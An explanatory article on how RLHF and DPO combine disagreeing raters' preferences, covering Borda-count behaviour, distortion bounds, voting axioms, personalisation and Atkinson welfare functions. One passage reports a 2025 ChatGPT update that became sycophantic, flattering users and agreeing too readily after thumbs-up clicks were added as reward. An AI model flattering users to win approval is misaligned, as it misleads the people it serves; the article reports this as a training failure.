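# Average, worst-off or weighted: how to combine people's feedback when training AI assistants

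## How many people's judgements become one assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on large language models, programs that generate text a small piece at a time. Developers first train such a model on a very large body of writing to predict how text continues. The model learns to write fluently, but a fluent continuation is often not what a person asking a question wants. Developers therefore add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and further training makes the kind they preferred more likely. A rater is anyone whose judgement is used in this training, whether a hired labeller or a user who presses a thumbs-up button.

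Raters disagree about politics, humour, risk, what counts as an insult, and whether an answer should be direct or include caveats. Yet a great many people use the same assistant. The training procedure combines the raters' views to produce it, whether or not anyone at the company chose how to combine them.

### From a comparison to a trained assistant

A well-documented example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Developers have since added other sources of reward, but comparisons remain in use. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning.

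The model generates two or more answers to a prompt, and a rater says which is best. OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, because one ranking yields many comparisons. Ranking four answers gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36.

The next step turns comparisons into numbers. A reward model is a second neural network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single score, $r(x,y)$. Fitting it requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, which puts the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

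$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means a 73 percent chance, and a lead of three points 95 percent. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing.

Training then looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the loss

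$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose, $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all comparisons in the dataset. The loss is large when the rejected answer has the higher score.

Last comes the assistant itself. Formally it is a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over answers. Training adjusts the policy to maximise

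$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is zero when the two are identical, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes drift. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, so a policy that moves far from the starting model may get high scores for text nobody would like. Without the penalty, the policy also tends to collapse onto one high-scoring answer.

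This last step is laborious, since the policy has to keep generating fresh answers for scoring. The same paper offers a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It starts from a known result: the policy that maximises the objective above is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is far too expensive. But one can turn the equation round and solve for the reward:

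$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is an implied score for each answer, which is positive if the policy being trained makes that answer likelier than the starting model did:

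$$s(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Putting this score where the reward model's score used to stand gives a loss on the policy alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big].$$

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly when the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order. In tests on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO matched or improved on reinforcement learning with a separate reward model in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

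### Where the combining happens

Neither loss includes a variable for the rater. Both average over comparisons, no matter who made them, and both produce one score or one policy for everybody.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives an example in which 60 percent of raters prefer direct answers and 40 percent prefer answers with careful caveats. Given many comparisons between one answer of each kind, the reward-model loss is lowest when $\sigma$ of the gap between their scores equals 0.6, so the direct answer scores higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4 points. The gap would be the same if every rater were undecided and picked the direct answer six times in ten. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method treats raters as interchangeable and their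 conflicts as noise around a shared truth.

How much the majority gains from those 0.4 points depends on the strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either answer. Training then multiplies the odds of the direct answer by $1.5^{1/\beta}$, according to the formula for the best policy. With $\beta = 1$, the assistant gives the direct answer 60 percent of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. With $\beta = 0.5$ it does so 69 percent of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$, 98 percent. DPO gives the same figures. The KL penalty is officially there to keep training stable, but it also determines how often the assistant gives the kind of answer that two in five raters asked for. With many answers instead of two, the pooled score behaves more like a voting rule, the Borda count, than like an average of satisfaction.

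Other parts of the pipeline also combine judgements. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems take a majority vote among raters before fitting anything, which turns a 60–40 split into a unanimous one. Because the losses are averages over comparisons, a rater who labels ten times as many pairs has ten times the influence. Hiring also affects whose judgements are included. OpenAI had about 40 raters for InstructGPT, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the researchers also shaped the results by writing the instructions and ruling on edge cases.

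Those raters agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. Most comparisons went to only one rater, to save money, so the data could not show where raters disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had learned only the preferences of its own raters. They split the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4 percent for raters in the training groups to 69.6 percent for those in the held-out group. This suggests that the model generalises to people recruited and screened in the same way, but it is little evidence about users who differ from them systematically. Ouyang and colleagues also doubted that the average rater was always the right target. They suggested that for text that disproportionately affects a minority group, the judgements of raters from that group might deserve extra weight.

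The decision to release a model can involve another round of averaging. After a failed ChatGPT update in April 2025, OpenAI explained that it tests candidate models on a small number of users and judges them by aggregate measures such as thumbs-up rates and side-by-side preferences. An update that pleases most users but badly annoys a few can easily pass such a test.

Replacing raters with written principles shifts the problem of combining people's views to the choice of principles. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model compares answers using a list of principles, and its judgements replace human ones. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, ask who should have a say in the list and how to merge their views. They describe ordinary RLHF on data from diverse people as an opaque or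 flawed form of preference aggregation. That seems fair, and people can't dispute an aggregation rule that is hidden from them.

### Three objectives and three standards

To choose a rule openly, a developer needs to express it in terms of utility, a number for how well an answer, or the assistant as a whole, serves a given rater. There are three main candidates:

- The mean objective maximises average utility over all raters.
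- The worst-group objective maximises the average utility of whichever group the assistant serves worst.
- The prioritarian objective maximises a sum in which a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is.

Halpern and colleagues give a small example in which the three objectives disagree. One answer gives every rater a utility of 2, while a second gives half the raters 3 and the other half 1. Both answers average 2, so the mean objective ranks them equally, but the worst-group and prioritarian objectives favour the first. If the second answer instead gives the better-off half 10, the mean objective favours it by a wide margin. The worst-group objective still favours the first answer, and the prioritarian objective can favour either, depending on how much extra weight it gives to people who are badly off.

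We can't determine mathematically which of these rules is right, but we can compare their effects. One standard is how well the assistant serves the majority. A rule that makes the assistant noticeably worse for most people to help a few slightly is hard to defend, and a company is unlikely to keep it.

Another question is what minorities are protected from. It matters whether a rater finds an answer a little too chatty or useless or degrading. It also matters whether the losses fall repeatedly on the same people. Gârbacea observes that someone in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style receives an assistant that is wrong on all three.

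The remaining standard is how easily the rule can be exploited, whether by people deliberately or through training without anyone intending it. Conitzer and colleagues describe a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. Honest ratings would average 5. If the rater reports 0 instead, the average drops to 4, which is closer to the 3 they wanted, so they have a reason to exaggerate. The failed ChatGPT update shows that training can also go wrong when raters are honest. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a further reward signal, and the updated model became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The company initially thought that several changes may have contributed together. It also said, in a passage that Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes, that the changes had weakened the main reward signal,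 "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

### Why personalisation does not remove the choice

One alternative is to stop giving everyone the same assistant. If each user's version follows that user's tastes, the 60 percent can have direct answers and the 40 percent can have caveats. Gârbacea argues for this and cites gains of 15 to 30 percent over non-personalised models on LaMP, a set of tests for personalised text tasks. The argument is strong for tone, length, format and technical depth, because one user's choice doesn't harm other users.

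It does not carry over to behaviour that affects other people. An assistant that helped a user harass a neighbour would give the user what they want but harm the neighbour, who is not its user. Gârbacea accepts this, and would handle factual accuracy, safety-critical information and harm to third parties the same way for all users, whatever they prefer. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes a method for personalised reward models, likewise suggests pairing them with a shared safety model that filters what they let through. But raters disagree about what counts as harm, so anyone setting a shared boundary has to resolve that disagreement.

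There is a case for making even safety more individual. *SafeCRS* (2026), a paper on systems that recommend things to users in conversation, argues that standard methods define safety for the population as a whole and so miss personal sensitivities, such as to horror. A system that knows a user's sensitivities could be more careful with that user. This adds protection for particular people on top of the common rules, but doesn't settle what the common rules should be.

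Users also share the assistant's defaults. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, separates defaults from hard rules, which no user or developer can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. A best guess about an unknown person has to favour some of the many people that person could be. The same is true of rules for one group of users, such as teenagers, who disagree among themselves as much as anyone. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August revision that clarified how assistants should relate to them.

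Personalisation is hardest for new users, because the system has no history to learn from, a problem engineers call a cold start. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then asks a new user a few well-chosen questions and infers the rest. The method matched users' true preferences 80.8 percent of the time, against 68.5 percent for a system trained by reinforcement learning. Because its inferences depend on earlier users' answers, they are presumably less accurate for people with unusual combinations of tastes.

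*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. A LoRA is a small add-on that adapts a large model, in this case to one person. The paper's method, LINEUP, learns a bank of reusable patterns from many users and adds only a tiny correction for each individual. On a news-classification test with a single past record per user, its accuracy was 0.806, against 0.793 for OPPU, a rival method that trains a separate add-on for every user. The paper concludes that the shared patterns already supply much of the personalisation. If so, it still matters how training weighs different people when building the shared part, even after everyone has a personal version.

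A developer could instead build a few assistants, each for a group with similar values. Ouyang and colleagues raised this option in 2022, but warned that such models might still affect the wider society, and that someone would have to decide which groups to represent and how people could opt out. Conitzer and colleagues add that some institutions cannot split into groups with separate assistants. If the US federal government adopts a system that affects all its citizens, for example, it may need a single one. Separate assistants may also have to deal with one another while pursuing different goals, which can turn disagreement among the raters into conflict between the assistants.

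## What standard training optimises when nobody chooses

Pooled training minimises a loss averaged over everyone's comparisons. This does not generally maximise average satisfaction, because a comparison records which answer a rater prefers but very little about how much the difference matters to them.

### Borda count by default

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identified the rule that training follows instead. They assume unlimited data, raters who compare every pair of answers to a prompt equally often, and a reward model that is free to give each answer any score. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons in which raters choose answer $a$ over answer $b$, taking $p(a,a)$ as one half. The Borda count of an answer is its average success against all $m$ answers:

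$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} p(a,b).$$

Their theorem is that the scores which minimise the Bradley-Terry loss rank the answers in exactly this order. The reason becomes clear at the point where the loss stops falling. There, a tiny change in any one score makes no difference, and for answer $a$ that condition works out as

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b).$$

The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for $a$, and the right side is the number it actually had. The left side grows with $r(a)$, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

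Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if raters always choose the answer they like better, an answer's Borda count is its percentile in each rater's own ranking, averaged over raters. The count is therefore the same whether a rater finds the top answer slightly or vastly better than the next one. If a rater's utilities follow a bell curve, percentiles barely change at the two ends, so very good and very bad answers count for less than they would in mean utility.

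Their example is an assistant that helps school students apply to college. It can mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, but most of its users are well off and would rather read about something else. Here it is with invented utilities:

| Answer | Well-off students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average utility | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With grant information | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 20% |
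| Without it | 6 | 1 | 5.0 | 80% |

The answer with grant information scores higher under the mean objective, but pooled training scores the answer without it higher, by $\ln 4$ or about 1.4 points. Pooled training would still favour the answer without it if students sometimes chose against their own preference, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Well-off students would then pick that answer 73 percent of the time and low-income students almost never would, so it would win 58 percent of comparisons. It would also win if the grant were worth 900 to the low-income students instead of 9, because a fifth of the raters can't cast more than a fifth of the votes.

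Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Borda count and the mean rank answers in the same order if raters' departures from the average are independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. That may be roughly true of small differences in taste, but it is false of the grant answer, which matters enormously to one identifiable group. They also show that the learned ranking can differ from the mean's even when the majority favours the answer with the higher mean in every pair.

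Borda count reduces the influence of strong preferences, which also has an advantage, because it limits how far the people with the most extreme preferences can shift the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a system that caters to those people could be dangerous.

### Why more comparisons do not help

Suppose the low-income students' utility for the grant answer is 2 instead of 9. They still prefer it to the other answer, so the votes still split 80–20 if students always choose what they prefer. But the grant answer's average utility is now 4.4, below the other answer's 5.0. The same votes can therefore come from two populations in which different answers have the higher average utility, so any method that uses only the votes will be wrong about one of them.

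Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for raters who always choose the answer they prefer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended it to any choice model, such as Bradley-Terry, in which choice probabilities vary continuously with utility. The result holds with as few as two answers and two types of rater, provided the data do not show who made which comparison. Numerical ratings would avoid the problem, since ordinary least-squares regression on them recovers the average, but the developer would have to assume that a 7 from one rater means the same as a 7 from another.

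### The winner depends on what raters compare

Borda count has a further oddity: an answer's score depends on which other answers raters compared it with. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two types of rater, A and B, in equal numbers:

| Answer | Utility for A | Utility for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| $y_2$ | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| $y_3$ | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

The mean objective picks $y_2$ however the developer collects the data, but the result of pooled training depends on how often $y_3$ appears in the comparisons. When raters compare $y_1$ and $y_2$ directly, $y_2$ wins 50.2 percent of the time. Against $y_3$, $y_1$ wins 57 percent and $y_2$ only 52 percent, so every extra comparison with $y_3$ helps $y_1$. If $y_3$ makes up 2 percent of the answers in the comparison pool, and the other two share the rest equally, $y_2$ has the highest Borda count. At 4 percent,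 $y_1$ does, even though nobody's opinion has changed and neither type of rater has $y_3$ as a favourite. More data would not help, because these figures already assume an unlimited amount.

The same mechanism can favour compromises that no group strongly wants. In another of their examples, a third of raters strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average utility, but DPO, which also follows Borda count, ranks medium ones highest.

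To see how often this might happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities from responses to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, or 20 percent, and the top option for 136. In half of the cases where the ranking could change, shifting less than 23 percent of the sampling probability was enough. These percentages may not carry over to chatbot answers. But a developer decides which answers raters see, usually for reasons such as cost or coverage, and that decision can change which answer the assistant learns to give.

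### How much average utility this can cost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how bad the result can get. They define distortion as the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the trained policy's average utility, for the least favourable population. A distortion of 2 means users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

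In their model, utilities run from 0 to 1 and each rater prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma\big(k\,(u(a)-u(b))\big)$. The number $k$ measures how sharply choices respond to utility. (The paper calls it β, but β already stands for the strength of the KL penalty.) If a rater prefers the worst possible answer to the best in 1 percent of comparisons between them, $k$ is about 4.6.

Some loss is unavoidable. Imagine that a small minority gets utility 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest, while the majority gets a tiny utility from every answer except that one. With the right group sizes, every comparison comes out 50–50. The special answer has a much higher average utility, but nothing in the votes gives it away. If each rater makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

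$$D(k) = \frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}},$$

which is 2.34 when $k$ is 4.6. If raters make several comparisons each, the limit still applies to any method that gives no special favour to an answer which loses to every other.

One method reaches this limit. Nash learning from human feedback does without scores, and looks for a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other permitted policy. The policy with the best average utility is among those opponents, so the trained policy can't fall too far behind it. RLHF and DPO have weaker guarantees:

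| Method | No limit on drift from the starting model | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | $D(k)$, or 2.3 at $k = 4.6$ | $D(k)$ |
| RLHF and DPO | At most $D(k)^2$, or 5.5 at $k = 4.6$; at least about $k$ when $k$ is large | Can grow exponentially with $k$ |

The exponential case requires a mismatch between the answers being compared and those the starting model usually gives. Suppose that most comparisons involve an answer $c$, which the majority loves but the starting model almost never gives. The majority gets some value from another answer, $a$, and none from $b$, which a tiny minority loves. Both $a$ and $b$ lose to $c$ nearly every time, but $b$'s few supporters give it slightly more wins, so it gets the higher score. The KL limit keeps the policy from moving to $c$, so it settles on $b$, although $a$ has a far higher average utility. If the developer also chooses the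 two answers in a pair together instead of drawing them independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound.

These are worst cases and do not predict what happens to a typical assistant. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when raters compare the starting model's own answers, as they usually did in early RLHF. A developer who reuses comparisons of another model's answers is closer to the worst case. Nash learning's better guarantee applies only to the average, so it does not protect any particular minority.

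### When unanimous preferences lose

The Borda theorem assumes that the reward model can score each answer independently. A real reward model calculates scores from features of the text, so changing one score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of features, and tests it against two standards from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices across all pairs form a consistent ranking, the scores reproduce it. Bradley-Terry training can fail both, even when it has every rater's complete ranking.

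*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how training can fail the first even with a single rater, though this seems almost impossible. In a version of its example with invented numbers, answers vary in friendliness and accuracy, and the rater cares ten times as much about accuracy. Answer $a$ is a full point friendlier than $b$ and equally accurate. Answer $c$ is 0.01 points less friendly than $b$ and 0.01 points more accurate. The rater therefore prefers $a$ to $c$ and $c$ to $b$.

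Suppose that the reward model has a fixed total weight to divide between the two features. Putting nearly all of it on friendliness fits the two comparisons that involve $a$, where the answers are far apart. The comparison between $b$ and $c$ hardly affects the loss, because those answers are so alike. The trained model therefore scores $b$ above $c$, even though the only rater prefers $c$. With several raters, no explicit limit is needed, because their disagreements penalise large weights, which has much the same effect.

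A more flexible reward model does not necessarily prevent these failures. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that both can still occur when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and that Pareto optimality can fail for small neural networks of any fixed width. They recovered Pareto optimality, but not majority consistency, in an idealised setting where the differences between compared answers are all the same size and spread evenly across all directions. They think Pareto failures matter most when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in constitutional AI, because large groups of people are rarely unanimous. An answer could then be more helpful and less toxic than another and still get a lower score.

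Flexibility also has a drawback, according to Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Majority preferences can form a cycle. For example, two-thirds of raters may prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two-thirds $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two-thirds $y_3$ to $y_1$. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because $y_1$ would have to score higher than itself. A crude reward model that can't tell some of these answers apart misses the cycle, along with other information. A finer one captures more of what raters want, but also more cycles that it can't fit. In tests on three preference datasets, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

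These proofs show that failures can happen, but not how common they are. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) provides some evidence. It introduces a training method that penalises such failures directly. On one dataset with labels from individual raters, the method produced 16 percent fewer failures than Bradley-Terry training of a linear model. This suggests that some failures in real data are avoidable, but that most remain.

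### The case that RLHF does better in practice

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works well if it breaks so many rules. They answer that the usual proofs assume many votes on each pair of answers, but in practice at most one rater usually labels a pair. They show that in that case RLHF does satisfy pairwise majority consistency and gives the highest score to any answer that beats every other. Where several raters label a pair, a developer can get the same guarantees by replacing their votes with a single majority label. This amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat.

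The argument fits what is known of real pipelines, including InstructGPT's, where most comparisons went to one rater. But when a pair has one label, the "majority" is one person, so the argument guarantees only that the scores agree with the recorded labels, which may not match what most people think. The proof also assumes that each answer's score is independent of the others, whereas a neural network gives similar answers similar scores. This in effect pools the single votes on those answers and brings back splits such as 60–40.

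Majority rule also differs from the mean objective. In the college example, a majority label turns an 80–20 vote against the grant information into a unanimous one. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of RLHF, which fails a fairness condition they call group preference matching. This condition concerns how well the spread of the assistant's answers reflects different subgroups.

### Repairs that aim at the true mean

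If comparisons alone can't identify the average in general, fixing this requires either an extra assumption or extra data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) add an assumption in *The Sign Estimator*. They first show how standard training goes wrong in a simplified setting with linear utilities and normally distributed differences between answers. In that setting, it recovers a weighted average of raters' preferences that gives the most weight to the people who are least sure of their choices and almost none to those with very strong preferences.

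Their remedy, the sign estimator, changes only the loss. The standard loss depends on how far apart the two scores are, while the sign estimator's loss depends only on whether the answer the rater chose has the higher score. Training therefore favours scores that match the majority's choice in as many comparisons as possible, and does not reward them for matching the size of the majority.

Majority voting ranks answers by average utility if raters' departures from the average are symmetric, so that for everyone who likes an answer more than average there is someone who likes it less by the same amount. Two answers with equal averages then split the vote 50–50, and if one has a higher average, it gets more than half.

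Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 language-model personas based on interviews with real people. The personas judged 43,834 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The estimator mispredicted the population's true average preference on 8 percent of pairs, compared with 12 percent for standard training. It also did better than a method that sorts raters into groups and fits a reward model to each, even though it doesn't require data on who made which comparison. The simulated preferences were not exactly symmetric, so the estimator can tolerate some departure from its symmetry assumption.

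The sign estimator would still leave out the grant information in the college example, though. The average student gains 0.8 from that information, but 80 percent of students are 1.8 points below the average and 20 percent are 7.2 points above it. Because this distribution is far from symmetric, the estimator would match the majority's preference. The method corrects a bias in standard training when opinion is balanced around the average, but it doesn't help when a few people have a great deal at stake, which is when the choice between the mean and Borda count matters most.

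Shirali and colleagues collect more data instead. If the developer knows which comparisons came from the same rater, it can estimate how much raters differ on a pair and partly correct DPO for it. If raters of every type judge every pair, training only on the pairs where they all agree recovers the mean exactly. Suppose that five students, four well off and one not, compare the two college answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a unanimous verdict favours the grant information are $e$ raised to the sum of their utility gaps, here $-1-1-1-1+8 = 4$, or about 55 to 1. The grant information is also the answer with the higher mean utility. But the five would be unanimous only about once in 190 comparisons, and the rest of the data would be discarded.

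That waste is hard to avoid. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types of rater, any DPO-style loss that reliably finds the best policy for the mean has to discard every comparison on which the types disagree. In a test with three simulated types and an eight-billion-parameter model, training only on comparisons where all the types agreed raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6 to 93.9 percent, and the DPO-trained policy's from 67.4 to 71.7 percent. They suggest it may be more practical to train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores, though this requires extra training and storage. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number.

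### What developers have disclosed

Leading developers have published very little about how they weight raters. The 2022 InstructGPT paper remains one of the fuller accounts, and it only suggests giving extra weight to affected minorities. As of late 2026, no leading developer appears to have published a weighting formula or named the welfare function it intends to maximise.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) write that RLHF "largely sidesteps" the question of how to reconcile people's preferences. That is an academic judgement about the method, and developers may do more in private. To work out which rule an assistant follows, an outsider would have to know which answers raters compared, how many raters judged each pair, and whether the developer merged their votes before training.

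## Choosing between the average, a weighting and the worst-off

Pooled training follows Borda count because of the mathematics of its loss, not because anyone argued for that rule. To choose a rule deliberately, a developer has to decide how much a gain to a badly served rater is worth compared with an equal gain to a well-served one. The mean objective values the two gains equally, while the worst-group objective gives the well-served rater's gain no value. Economists have a formula that covers both answers and everything between them, but it requires utilities that are positive and comparable across raters, which is a large assumption in practice.

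### From the average to the minimum in one formula

The British economist Tony Atkinson introduced the formula to compare income distributions. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, applied it to the incomes of whole countries, but it works for any positive quantity. For $n$ raters with utilities $u_1, \dots, u_n$, the welfare function is

$$W_\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \frac{u_i^{1-\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon},$$

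with $\log u_i$ in place of the fraction when $\varepsilon = 1$. The parameter $\varepsilon$ is the inequality aversion. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, describes $W$ as the evaluation of an independent judge, with $\varepsilon$ as part of that judge's values. No amount of data from raters can tell a developer what $\varepsilon$ should be.

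Differentiating the formula shows what $\varepsilon$ does. A small gain to a rater whose utility is $u$ counts in proportion to

$$u^{-\varepsilon}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$, every gain has the same weight, which gives the mean objective. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a gain to a rater with twice the utility gets half the weight, and at $\varepsilon = 2$ it gets a quarter. As $\varepsilon$ grows without limit, only the rater with the lowest utility matters.

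The values of $W$ are hard to interpret, so Atkinson converted them into an equally distributed equivalent, the utility which, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution:

$$\xi_\varepsilon = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i^{1-\varepsilon}\Big)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

This is the ordinary mean at $\varepsilon = 0$, the geometric mean at $\varepsilon = 1$ and the minimum in the limit. It ranks distributions in the same order as $W$ but in the same units as utility. Comparing it with the average utility $\bar u$ gives the Atkinson index of inequality:

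$$I_\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{\xi_\varepsilon}{\bar u}.$$

An index of 0.1 means that the judge would give up 10 percent of average utility to have the rest shared equally.

Atkinson suggested choosing $\varepsilon$ by imagining that money is carried from a richer person to a poorer one in a leaky bucket, and asking how much could leak out before the transfer stopped being worthwhile. Creedy calculates that if the richer person has twice as much, a judge with $\varepsilon = 1$ would accept a leak of 50 percent, and one with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ only 13 percent. But values of $\varepsilon$ chosen for incomes don't carry over to utilities. A high $\varepsilon$ for incomes may just reflect that an extra dollar does less for a rich person, which a good measure of utility already takes into account.

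### Three assistants compared

Suppose 80 percent of raters belong to a majority and 20 percent to a minority, and the developer can build any one of three assistants. The last five columns give each assistant's equally distributed equivalent.

| Assistant | Majority | Minority | Mean (ε = 0) | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | **7.60** | 6.66 | 5.29 | 2.98 | 2 |
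| B | 7.5 | 5 | 7.00 | **6.92** | **6.82** | **6.46** | 5 |
| C | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.58 | 5.58 | 5.58 | 5.58 | **5.5** |

A ranks highest under the mean objective, C under the worst-group objective, and B under most of the rules in between. As $\varepsilon$ increases, B overtakes A at about 0.76, but C overtakes B only at about 15.6.

The reason is that the majority loses much more for each point the minority gains in the move from B to C than in the move from A to B. From A to B, each majority rater loses 1.5 points and each minority rater gains 3. Because the majority is four times as large, it loses 2 points in total for every point the minority gains. From B to C, each majority rater loses 1.9 points and each minority rater gains only 0.5, so the majority loses more than 15 points for every point gained. This move also leaves the majority almost as badly off as the minority, so a rule that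 gives more weight to people with low utility starts to give more weight to the majority's losses too.

An $\varepsilon$ of 15.6 is hard to defend as a moral view. With assistant B, minority raters have a utility of 5 and majority raters have 7.5, yet this $\varepsilon$ makes a small gain to a minority rater count about 560 times as much as the same gain to a majority rater. The worst-group objective is even more extreme. If C gave everyone 5.01, that objective would rank it above B, even though four-fifths of raters would each lose 2.49 points and the others would each gain only 0.01. No rule in the family with an $\varepsilon$ below about 800 would rank C above B in that case.

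The example suggests that an objective can give extra weight to badly served users without ignoring everyone else. The worst-group objective, which people sometimes present as the natural alternative to the average, is an extreme member of a large family of objectives, and much milder members also rule out assistant A.

The milder rules take the minority's size into account. If the minority made up 10 percent of raters instead of 20, the switch from A to B would need an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.6, and the geometric mean would pick A. The worst-group objective would choose C even if the minority were one rater in a thousand. This protects small groups from being outvoted, but it also lets a very small group control the result.

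### What the formula assumes

Why this formula and not some other? Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, derives it from conditions that a welfare function might reasonably meet:

- Raising anyone's utility raises the score.
- It makes no difference which rater has which utility.
- Small changes in utility don't make the score jump.
- Raters whom a choice doesn't affect have no influence on it.
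- Multiplying everyone's utility by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged.

Together these conditions leave only sums of powers or logarithms. Two further conventions fix the units: doubling every utility doubles the score, and the score is 1 if everyone has a utility of 1. This leaves only the power means, which are the equally distributed equivalents above. Cousins then adds the Pigou-Dalton principle, under which moving some utility from a better-off rater to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, never lowers the score. That rules out negative values of $\varepsilon$, which would favour the better off.

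The minimum fails the first condition, because improving assistant A for the majority doesn't raise its score. Suppose another group of users gets a utility of 1 from every assistant the developer can build, perhaps because the model handles their language badly. A, B and C would then score the same under the worst-group objective, which would give the developer no reason to improve any of them for anyone else.

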